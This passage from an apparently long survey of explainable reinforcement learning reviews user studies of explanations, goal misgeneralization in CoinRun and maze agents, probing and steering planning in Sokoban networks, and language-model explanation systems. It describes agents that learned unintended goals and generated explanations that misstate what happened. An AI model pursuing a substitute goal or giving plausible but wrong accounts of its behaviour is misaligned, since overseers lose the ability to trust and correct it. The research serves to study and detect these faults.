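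These formulas compare methods of one type. They can't be used to decide whether an engineer would do better with a feature ranking, a policy summary or reward bars, and they don't measure whether the engineer understands any of them. The paper's best evidence that explanations are useful is a case the formulas don't cover. At the games company NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work, a computer-controlled fighter was supposed to follow an ordinary attack with a special move, but it kept attacking twice first. TabularSHAP indicated that the main reason was an input marking the special move as not allowed. The engineers then found that, because of a programming error, the software no longer registered the fighter as standing on the ground after an attack, which made the move illegal. After they fixed the error, the fighter learned the combination.

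TabularSHAP explained a set of decision trees trained to imitate the fighter, so its explanation could have been wrong about the network itself. That hardly mattered here, because the engineers could check the explanation by fixing the error and retraining. This is a single success selected by the method's developers, but it shows a use for explanations that no one would have predicted from the benchmark scores.

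### What counts as an objective test

Xiong and colleagues call every test with people subjective, even one that asks them to predict the agent's decisions. They worry that the results depend on the participants' abilities and that people favour simple, persuasive explanations. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) instead call a measure subjective if people report their own confidence, understanding or satisfaction, and objective if researchers observe what people do. They argue that an explanation should be actionable, meaning it can affect human behaviour.

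The more useful distinction is between predictions and self-reports. A prediction is right or wrong whatever the participant thinks of the explanation, and differences in ability are a reason to recruit enough people rather than leave them out. Gyevnar and Towers don't want to abolish self-reports, but they are also right that the answers depend heavily on how researchers word the questions. Researchers need both kinds of measure to find out whether an explanation makes people confident when they are wrong.

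They list several objective tasks, which would look roughly like this for the courier robot:

| What people have to do | Question about the robot | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it go left or right? | Easy to guess, and of little use for long tasks |
| Identify the overall goal | Is it trying to deliver parcels or to avoid damage? | Someone has to train an agent for every possible goal |
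| Identify the next subgoal | Is it heading for the bridge? | Researchers don't agree on what a subgoal is |
| Find what would change the action | How icy must the road be for it to go right? | The smallest change is expensive to compute |
| Complete a task together with the agent | How many parcels can they deliver? | People may succeed without the explanation |

Each task also rules out explanations that give away the answer. Someone who has just read that the robot would go right if the risk were above 24% can answer the fourth question without understanding anything. Septon and colleagues' test of reward bars had a milder version of this problem.

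Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that sees no explanation. The chess study by Puri and colleagues had such a group, which showed that two saliency maps made players perform worse. Without it, those maps would only have looked less helpful than SARFA. Alternatively, the control group could read a plain description of the agent's next action, which would show what people can work out from the action alone.

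### Which goal is Ms. Pac-Man pursuing?

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, put one of these tasks into practice. They note that most objective studies ask people to predict the next action, although an agent learns to maximise its reward over a whole episode. They therefore trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards:

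- *Eat dots*: one point for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts*: one point for each pill, and one for each ghost eaten while it is vulnerable.
- *Survive*: half a point for every time step alive.
- *Lose a life*: minus half a point for every time step alive, so that the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. It tests whether people can recognise when an agent is pursuing a strange goal, which is important for finding faults.

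Participants saw a moment from the game with one of four types of explanation, and chose which of four goals the agent was pursuing. Dataset similarity showed a video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training. The reward summary used words and a graph to describe which rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, based on the temporal decomposition that Towers had helped develop. The action description stated the agent's next action in words. SARFA highlighted the parts of the screen that mattered for that action.

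The researchers recruited 100 English speakers in North America and the UK through a crowdsourcing website. Each participant answered four questions for every type of explanation and rated their confidence after each question. After each set of four, they also rated how easy the task was and how well they had understood the agent's goal. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right on average.

| | Dataset similarity | Reward summary | Action description | SARFA |
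|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53.0% | 34.9% | 28.7% | 22.5% |
| People with three or four of four right | 44 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.01 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Self-rated ease (1–5) | 3.23 | 2.61 | 3.06 | 2.72 |

About five people in a hundred would get at least three answers right by guessing. Only the video explanation clearly beat that rate, and people who saw it still answered wrong almost half the time.

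The average accuracy for the reward summary hides a large difference between goals. People were right 50.5% of the time about the agent whose goal was to lose a life, but did little better than chance on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. With the action description, people did best on the agent whose goal was to survive (46.5%). Their expectations probably explain part of this, because they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers, though it was correct in only 100.

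With SARFA, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For the agent whose goal was to die, most votes went to eating dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people consider important for a goal differ from those that matter to the network. If so, a map can be accurate about the network and still mislead people. The result doesn't contradict the chess study, where SARFA helped players with single moves.

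Self-ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. People rated the action description almost the same as the video for understanding, but gave far fewer correct answers with it. Within each type of explanation, people who said they understood more were generally no more accurate. For the video, accuracy did rise with confidence in individual answers, from 31% for "unconfident" to 60% for "very confident". But only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers for the action description were right. With SARFA, people were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and 24% of those were right. Wang and colleagues found something similar in 2016.

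People who spent more time on the whole survey were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.33). On individual questions, correct and incorrect answers took similar amounts of time, except with the action description, where correct answers took longer (p = 0.029). This exception may be due to chance, since it was one of four such tests.

Towers and colleagues conclude that the field still has large performance gaps, but one study can't support a general verdict on XRL. It covers a single game and four explanations, and leaves out policy summaries, reward bars and causal explanations. The task also suits some methods better than others, since a video of the agent chasing ghosts comes close to showing its goal directly, while a highlighted patch for one move doesn't. The study is meant to imitate debugging, but its participants were lay people who took a median of 14 minutes to complete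 the whole survey. Engineers debug with more time and knowledge, and would probably get more out of a graph of expected rewards, which the lay participants rated hardest to understand.

Towers and colleagues mention further weaknesses. Some participants found the instructions confusing, each method was tested with only four questions, and the survey had no checks for people who clicked through without reading. The agents also played imperfectly, so even a faithful explanation might describe an action that didn't serve the goal. There was no group without an explanation, although the action description comes close to the control that Gyevnar and Towers proposed. The reward summary scored about six percentage points higher than the action description, and the video about 24 points higher.

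Three of the four methods came from Towers's own earlier work. This could have biased the study in their favour, but two of the three did poorly, which makes the results more credible. The finding on self-ratings is better supported than the ranking of the methods, because researchers have found the same with other agents, tasks and explanations. It casts doubt on many of the 55 user studies in Saulières's count, since researchers often ask participants only for their opinions of the explanations.

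### Learning from neighbouring fields

Researchers outside XRL have worked on many of the same problems. Saulières points to algorithmic recourse, a supervised learning approach that looks for the series of actions that leads to a different decision with the least effort. If the courier robot would have gone right had it been on the opposite bank of the river, recourse would also recommend a route to that bank. Saulières found only one XRL method that directly follows this approach, a later one by Gajcin and Dusparic. He also urges researchers to read surveys on software verification and on explainable planning, where programs compute their actions from a known model.

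Baier and colleagues go further and call for XRL to merge with explainable planning and explainable robotics. There is a good case for this. The customer would ask the same questions whether the robot learned its route or computed it. Ideas have also moved between these fields before. Hayes and Shah developed their three questions for robot controllers, and Saulières describes a later method that uses a graph to answer the same questions about learned policies. A merged field could also share tests, which would make it easier to find out whether an explanation that works for a planner also works for a trained network.

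A merger would not remove the main technical difference, though. A planner's explanation can be checked against the model that produced the plan, but a deep network has no such model. The tests by Towers and colleagues measure whether people identify the right goal, but they don't show how the network pursues it. Finding that out requires examining the network's internal activity.

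## The fourth generation: reading plans and goals inside the network

In the fourth generation, an explanation is a tested account of the computation that produces an agent's behaviour. Researchers look for activations (the numbers artificial neurons output for a given input) that encode relevant information, such as a target's location or the route to it. They then change those activations and check whether the agent acts as their account predicts. Part of the motivation came from agents that did well in training but had learned the wrong goal.

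### Alike in training, different afterwards

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

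They call this goal misgeneralisation. In a changed environment, the agent remains competent but appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one, so it earns little. Their formal definition compares two ways of accounting for the agent's path τ through the new environment:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The sum p_agt is the probability of the path if the agent was pursuing some reward function R, averaged over all the reward functions it might have. The sum p_dev is the probability of the same path if it came from some policy d without a goal. Both sums weight each candidate by η, its prior plausibility. An agent misgeneralises if its reward is low and p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev. Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums for a small grid world. For the video games, they proposed a plausible goal and checked whether the behaviour fitted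 it. The CoinRun agent might have learned to run right or to head for the wall at the end of the level, and further experiments favoured running right.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up was always worthwhile. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless.

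An agent that seeks coins and an agent that runs right can act identically on every training level. Clips from training would look the same for both, and a surrogate tree fitted to those levels could describe either. The courier robot that follows blue signs has the same kind of fault, which stays hidden as long as every short road has a sign. The agent's own value estimates may not reveal its goal either. Langosco and colleagues found that the part of the CoinRun agent that chose actions and the part that estimated values had learned different substitutes for the coin.

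More varied training greatly reduced the problem, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) later replicated the CoinRun result and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But engineers can only vary features they have noticed. Behavioural tests can also be hard to interpret, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent collected the coin 55.5% of the time. The standard agent did so only about 3.6 percentage points more often, possibly because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

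### Reading a concept, then changing it

In 2020, Hilton and colleagues published *Understanding RL Vision*, an early study of an agent's internal network. They used attribution methods, a family that includes saliency maps, to examine how a CoinRun agent processes its screen. McGrath and colleagues then looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and used simple probes to detect some of them in its network.

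A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a concept from a network's activations. The usual kind is linear and calculates a score for each possible answer k:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of activations and w_k is the list of weights the probe learns for that answer. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe picks the answer with the highest score.

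Suppose a probe on the courier robot's camera network correctly distinguishes light ice from heavy ice 95% of the time. The network's activations then contain information that separates the two, but the robot may not use it. A network that processes pictures of roads will carry many details that never affect a decision, and this robot may still follow blue signs. If heavy ice always lay under trees in the probe's training pictures, the probe may also be detecting trees rather than ice.

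An intervention can test whether the robot uses the information. The researcher keeps the picture the same and pushes the activations in the direction that the probe associates with heavy ice. If the robot weighs the risk, it should now turn right, as it does when the ice really is heavy, but if it follows signs, it should still turn left. Atrey and colleagues tested claims about saliency maps in a similar way, but changed the game rather than the network.

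This test needs a random push of the same size as a control, because the two roads are nearly equal in value and almost any disturbance might tip the decision. The push towards heavy ice should change the robot's choice more reliably than the random push does.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) intervened on an agent that Langosco's team had trained. The agent controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a five-by-five area of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

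The researchers first tried to predict the mouse's choice from outside the network. They collected 5,000 mazes with a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, and a formula using three distances was right 82.4%. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps, so the mouse seemed to respond to cheese that looked close.

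About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues found by inspection eleven channels that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels carry only the cheese's position, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels carry nothing else, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, it changed the most likely move where the routes split in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels probably carry a little other information as well.

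They could also steer the mouse by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading straight to the chosen square, which was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also encode its location elsewhere.

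A more important gap in the account is that the researchers didn't identify what in the network draws the mouse to the corner. They located its other goal, the cheese, but the corner goal causes the fault. The edits also worked less well for squares far from the route to the corner.

### A plan for every square

An agent with a target, such as the cheese, also has to find a way to it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent can learn to plan without being given a model of its environment or a search procedure. They studied Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

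Their agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with a memory. Each of its three layers has a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates all layers three times before each move. These updates are called ticks. The agent solved 97.3% of new levels. It also solved more of the difficult levels when the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move. This looks like planning, but it could in principle come from elaborate rules of thumb.

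Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts. They guessed that such a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- from which direction the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

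Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

For each square, a linear probe received only the 32 numbers at the matching position in one layer. A control probe received the contents of the same square on the board. The table shows results for the middle layer, along with results for probes that received a three-by-three patch of squares. It reports F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The scores are averaged over the five answers so that "never", the most common one, doesn't dominate.

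| What the probe receives | Agent's next step | Next push of a box |
|---|---|---|
| Network, one position | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network, three by three positions | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Board, three by three squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The control probes had little chance of doing well, since one square of the board contains almost no information about the route. But a linear probe with 32 inputs is also far too simple to solve a Sokoban level, so the network must have already done most of the computation. The wider patch helped the control much more than it helped the network probe, which suggests that the network stores its answer for each square at the matching position.

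Probing also gave evidence against the idea that the agent stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes for the action one to ten steps ahead received a layer's entire grid and had 64 times as many weights, yet they beat their control by only a small margin. Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent doesn't plan in this way, although the result applies only to lists that a linear probe could read.

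### Watching the plan form

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions for all squares as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grew at once. In one level, the arrows at first led a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the way. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that worked replaced this one.

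The plan improved while the agent waited. Over five enforced waiting steps, or 15 ticks, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did. The researchers also built levels where an obvious first push would close off a corridor with another box at its far end. To solve at least half of these levels, the agent needed no waiting steps if the corridor was two squares long, and three if it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the plan has to grow backwards along the corridor before it can affect the first move.

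When the researchers opened a shorter route by removing a wall during a level, the agent sometimes switched to it and sometimes kept to its old plan.

### Making the agent take the long way round

To test whether the arrows guide the agent, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the activations at a chosen square:

g′ = g + w_k

This pushes the network towards answer k for that square. They designed levels with a short and a long way to the goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the weights for "never" along the short way and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent went the long way and still solved the level. As a control, they added random numbers of similar overall size. They used 200 levels in which the agent itself had two paths and 200 in which a box had two routes:

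| Success rate | Agent's path, probe weights | Agent's path, random | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the control, random numbers also sent the agent the long way in about 30% of attempts in most conditions. Results varied widely between sets of random numbers, perhaps because some disturbances along the short way are enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe's weights did much better in every condition, though the advantage was only 25 percentage points for box routes in layer 1.

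In a further experiment, the interventions helped the agent, which is harder to attribute to disruption because random disturbances are much less likely to produce a correct solution to a puzzle. The agent failed all 200 levels of another set unless it had time to wait. Adding an arrow into the corridor, or one that moved the blocking box aside, let it solve levels of this kind without waiting.

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent from the first fifth of its training. The probes began to work well in the same period that the agent began to benefit from waiting. This is one of the few XRL results on how a behaviour develops, though the shared timing does not show that either change depends on the other.

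### How the arrows spread

The probes could decode the plan, but they didn't show how the network constructs it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied the weights of another DRC agent for Sokoban. They could read this agent's plan without probes, because many of the network's 96 channels (32 in each layer) correspond to a single direction. They call these path channels. If a path channel for "right" is active at a square, a box on that square will be pushed right.

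The researchers counted 59 path channels, including some that combine several directions. When they erased these channels' memory from one step to the next, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also tested 37 randomly chosen path channels, and erasing their memory lowered the share by 41.3%.

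The plan spreads through kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new activation from the old activations of the square and its neighbours. Suppose a box stands on the first of five squares in a row and the target is on the fifth. The box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In simplified form, the network does the following:

1. It activates the "right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 4, next to the target.
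2. A forward kernel activates square 2, because a box pushed right from square 1 lands there.
3. A backward kernel activates square 3, because a box pushed right from there lands on square 4.
4. The two halves meet, and the route is complete.

Other kernels pass the activation to a channel for a different direction, so a route can turn a corner. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it if it leads nowhere. If two directions compete at the same square, the more active channel suppresses the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between two competing channels, both routes stayed active.

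First-generation explanations needed a model of what each action does. These kernels contain part of such a model, which the agent learned from experience and the researchers recovered from its weights. The model is simple because Sokoban is deterministic. A network controlling the courier robot would also have to represent the 20% risk on the ice.

The account led to predictions that would have been hard to make from behaviour alone. The agent seems to favour whichever route connects first and most strongly. In ordinary play that is usually the short one, so its behaviour could also be explained as an attempt to avoid the 0.1-point penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both routes were two squares short of completion, the network completed both and kept the longer one.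 When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it kept the short one.

They also used the account to fix a failure. The agent had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded before the two ends met. In one type of zigzag level, it failed on boards larger than 15 by 15. When they multiplied by 1.2 the weights that maintain and extend the plan, the agent could solve such levels on boards up to 25 by 25.

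Taufeeque and colleagues criticise the earlier probes for finding a representation that is "predictive, not causal", because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely vary along with the plan. When they tried to change the agent's next action, editing the channels for the agent's own movements succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for a probe. For box movements, the rates were much closer, at 86.3% and 82.5%. The criticism is therefore fair for the agent's path but too strong for boxes. These figures aren't comparable with those of Bush's team, because that team steered the agent through a whole level.

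### Small games and expert readers

These results all come from a few small networks. The DRC is an especially favourable case because its internal grid matches the board, whereas a courier robot with a camera has no such ready-made map. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that other networks and games may lead to different algorithms. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more DRC agents trained separately, so the result isn't an accident of one training run. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a ResNet, a more common type of network without a memory, but they call this evidence preliminary. In two of the four levels they illustrate, the plan was still wrong at the tenth layer.

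Findings about larger networks are less complete. Taufeeque and colleagues cite evidence that superhuman chess networks look a few moves ahead, but this evidence describes one mechanism, not how the networks play as a whole. They add that studies of language models have mostly explained simpler algorithms than the one found in the Sokoban network.

The work also takes a lot of expert labour. The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and still couldn't interpret 21 of them. The team also can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan. Some of the labour could be automated. When a program labelled channels by how well they predict later moves, its labels for box and agent movements matched the manual ones fairly well (an F1 score of 0.74).

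Even with automation, researchers have to supply the hypotheses, because a probe finds only concepts that someone thought to look for. In the maze, the researchers knew about the corner because the cheese had been there during training. To find an unknown wrong goal, an engineer might do better to vary the environment first, then examine the network when the agent's behavior looks odd. Examining the network is most useful when varying the environment is expensive or dangerous, or when two explanations fit everything the agent has done.

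Ordinary users have gained little so far. Arrows on a Sokoban board are easy to read, and a customer could follow similar arrows on a street map, but neither Sokoban study tested whether they help people predict the agent. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and taught them to chess grandmasters. The grandmasters were among the few people equipped to understand such concepts, and the lessons were about chess. A customer who wants to know why the robot is on the ice would still need someone to translate the activations into words.

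## The fourth generation: explanations in words, and agents that are language models

A customer who asks why the robot is on the ice expects an answer in sentences. Large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, have changed XRL in two ways. Researchers use them to explain other agents, such as a program that controls water pumps. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning and let them act on their own, so these models are now agents that need explaining too.

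### What a human player would have said

Researchers were putting agents' actions into everyday language before today's language models. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) trained a network to do this for Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. Twelve people played while thinking aloud, then matched what they had said to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers turned these pairs into a grammar that could produce a suitable sentence for any move, and trained a translation network on the grammar's output. On three maps, 69% to 80% of the network's sentences gave the right kind of reason according to the grammar. A program that always gave the most common reason was right 17% to 20% of the time.

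The network received only the move and the positions before and after it, not the agent's Q-values or anything else about how the agent chose. It would therefore produce the same sentence for a frog that moved right to dodge a car and a frog that had learned to go right at that spot regardless of cars.

Ehsan and colleagues define a rationalisation as what a person would most likely have said if he or she had been in control, and they acknowledge that it need not reflect the real decision process. They argue that people often lack full access to their own reasons too and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from the answer. That is true, but listeners can assume that another person's mind works roughly like their own, which they can't assume about a Q-learning agent. Ehsan and colleagues themselves note that such agents don't learn Frogger the way people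 do.

In a user study, 53 adults imagined that they were trapped under a protective dome and depended on robots to fetch food. They watched three robots that moved identically. One explained its moves with the network's sentences, one only announced them ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants were significantly more satisfied with the explanations than with either alternative, and one said that the robot giving them "felt like a friend". This is evidence that people like rationalisations, but participants could have liked invented reasons just as much. The researchers planned to test how inaccurate the sentences could be before people lost confidence in them.

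They later renamed the approach rationale generation, because "rationalisation" sounds like making excuses. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) dropped the grammar in the follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation*, and trained directly on what players said. The game paused for ten seconds after each move so that the player could explain it. One version of the generator used only a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, which is all a Q-learning agent needs to play well, and another used the whole board.

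The whole-board version produced longer, more detailed rationales, which participants preferred, when the context allowed, for understanding how the agent behaves. But if the agent sees only the window, a whole-board rationale can mention a log that the agent could not have seen, in which case the preferred explanation would certainly be false.

### Routing a question to a tool

A language model has something more solid to report if an existing XRL method first calculates the explanation. This is the idea of Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*. Their test case is an agent that controls two pumps to hold the water in two tanks at set levels. Each pump affects both tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other. An operator types a question, and a language model in five different roles works out the answer:

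1. The coordinator matches the question to a tool and fills in the settings, such as the time in question. If no tool fits, it returns an error.
2. If the tool needs new code, the coder writes it.
3. The code runs. If it crashes, the debugger uses the error message to suggest a repair, and the coder tries again.
4. If the code runs, the evaluator checks whether the resulting behaviour is what the operator asked for. If not, the code goes back for repair.
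5. The explainer receives the tool's graphs and a description of the tanks, and writes a short answer.

The tools cover three types of explanation. One uses Shapley values to estimate how much each input contributed to an action. Another splits the Q-value by kind of reward and by time step at once:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ,ₖ]

Here rₜ,ₖ is the reward of kind k that arrives t steps from now. Towers and colleagues, who had suggested this combination, retrained their agents to split values by time. Kim and colleagues instead ran a simulator and recorded the rewards, following an earlier method that traces the most probable future. This works for water tanks because they behave predictably. At the icy junction, the most probable future is a safe crossing, so a single run of this kind would omit the damage.

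The remaining tools simulate alternatives. An operator can ask for a fixed pump voltage, for a different rule such as switching each pump between two voltages, or for behaviour in a certain style. If she asks for more "conservative" control, the coordinator translates the word into a number α and smooths the agent's actions:

a′ₜ = a′ₜ₋₁ + α (aₜ − a′ₜ₋₁)

The agent's action is aₜ, and a′ₜ is the altered one. If a pump is running at 2 volts and the agent selects 6, an α of 0.3 raises the voltage only to 3.2. An α above 1 makes the control more aggressive.

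Kim and colleagues tested the routing on 90 questions that they had prepared, ten times for each model:

| Language model | Correct tool, with example questions | Correct tool, with descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

The best setting misrouted about two questions in 90 and the worst about 13. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled, so some were probably harmless. GPT-4.1 filled in the settings correctly every time. But real operators' questions may be harder to understand than the prepared ones, as people's questions were in the pilot studies for ASQ-IT.

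When a request needed a new control rule, the system had up to ten attempts at writing the code. It needed fewer attempts and failed less often with the debugger, because without it the system often got stuck on the same error.

The system runs these checks on the code but doesn't check the explainer's sentences. Kim and colleagues judged those themselves, and didn't test whether operators understood them. In one example, they asked what would happen if, for 200 seconds, the pumps did the opposite of what the agent chose. The aim was to stop the first tank's level from briefly moving away from its target. They read the graphs as showing that this worked at once for the first tank but made the same problem worse in the second. According to the generated answer in their supplement, however, it amplified the problem and destabilised both tanks. Control got worse overall in both accounts, but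 the generated answer would have misinformed an operator who cared mainly about the first tank.

They also corrected an error in their Shapley calculation late. The language model had already written an explanation of the faulty values, so a fluent explanation is not evidence that the numbers behind it are right.

### Turning a sentence into a rule

If a sentence describes when an agent takes an action, software can convert it into a rule and test it. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. They were concerned that people tend to prefer text to graphs but can rely on it too much.

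Their framework uses a language model only to turn the user's question into a database query. The query retrieves recorded situations, such as all those in which the agent turned left. Software sorts each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high", groups similar situations, and keeps the conditions shared within each group. It then uses a fixed template to write the sentence. The researchers also tried three language models for this last step, but all three left out part of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

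The same condition can be part of the explanation for two different actions. Suppose the courier robot met light ice 100 times and turned left 90 times and right ten times. For the condition "the ice is light", the extracted rule gives "left" a weight of 0.9 and "right" a weight of 0.1, and it picks the action with the highest total weight. The researchers then count how often the rules choose the same action as the agent. They can also let the rules choose the actions in place of the agent and measure the reward.

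The framework builds on Hayes and Shah's method, which allows only yes-or-no conditions. With two levels per measurement, that method produced no explanation for two of the four tasks, because every combination of levels occurred and no distinctive condition was left to report. Averaged over the four tasks, increasing the number of levels from two to five raised the share of the agent's actions that the new framework's rules matched from 74.7% to 80.2%, but also lengthened the explanations from about 15 conditions to 20.

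The most interesting results come from a simulated mobile phone network, in which agents tilt the antennas to improve the signal:

| | Agent's actions matched | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 11.08 |
| Rules from Hayes and Shah's method | 72.0% | 10.54 |
| New rules, two levels | 70.4% | 10.88 |
| New rules, six levels, tuned for accuracy | 80.2% | 10.10 |

The rules that imitated the agent most closely received the lowest reward, so choosing by reward alone would have selected a less faithful explanation. The six-level version is better for an operator who wants to understand the agent. The two-level version, which loses only about 2% of the reward, is better for one who wants to replace it.

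As with surrogate trees, the rules could match every recorded action and still be wrong about what caused it. The scores are also for text from a template, so they don't show how accurate a language model's own wording would be.

### Prompting, tree search and fine-tuning

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested the models' own wording in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. They asked seven language models to explain single actions of agents for cart-pole and Lunar Lander. Each request described the task, the state and the action, and listed how much each input had influenced the action, as calculated from the agent's network. Such help seems necessary, because in work they cite by Lu and colleagues, language models struggled to infer how an agent decides from its recorded behaviour alone.

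They compared three methods:

- *Prompting*: the model writes one explanation, reasoning step by step.
- *Tree search*: the model writes an explanation, criticises it, rewrites it and scores each version, then continues from the most promising one. It does this four times.
- *Fine-tuning*: the model first trains on 500 explanations per task. A stronger model wrote them, and the researchers checked them by hand.

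Experts gave each explanation 0 to 2 points for soundness and 0 to 2 for fidelity. A sound explanation is correct about the physics and connects the action to the agent's goal. An explanation with high fidelity mentions the inputs that influenced the action most. The soundness scores for Lunar Lander, the harder task, include:

| Language model | Prompting | Tree search | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
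| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

Fidelity scores were similar. Tree search helped GPT-4o most, and fine-tuning helped the small models most. The smallest model seems to have been limited mainly by its ability to judge explanations. When a stronger model criticised and scored the explanations it wrote, the smallest model reached 2.00 without fine-tuning.

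These models are now old, and o1-preview already scored perfectly on both tasks. Current models can presumably explain a lunar lander easily, so the definitions of the scores matter more than the ranking. Fidelity measures agreement with a list in the prompt. A model can score 2 by repeating the list correctly even if the list is wrong about the network, and earlier tests on Atari agents showed how easily that happens.

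Soundness has a more serious problem, which is that its scoring can penalize accurate explanations of badly trained agents. It works for competent agents, but they need explaining least. An explanation gets 0 points if it contradicts the agent's objective, as in the paper's example, "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad." But a badly trained agent might do that. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it had learned the wrong goal. An accurate explanation of this would fail the test, while one claiming that each step brings the agent closer to the coin might pass.

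Belouadah and colleagues also used three language models as scorers. The models' scores agreed fairly well with those of the experts (a weighted kappa of 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement), though the abstract gives 0.77. Automatic scoring makes larger tests practical, but it has the same two problems.

### An agent that writes down its reasons

Language models can also write readable policies for other agents, but many now act as agents themselves. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. In MDP terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens.

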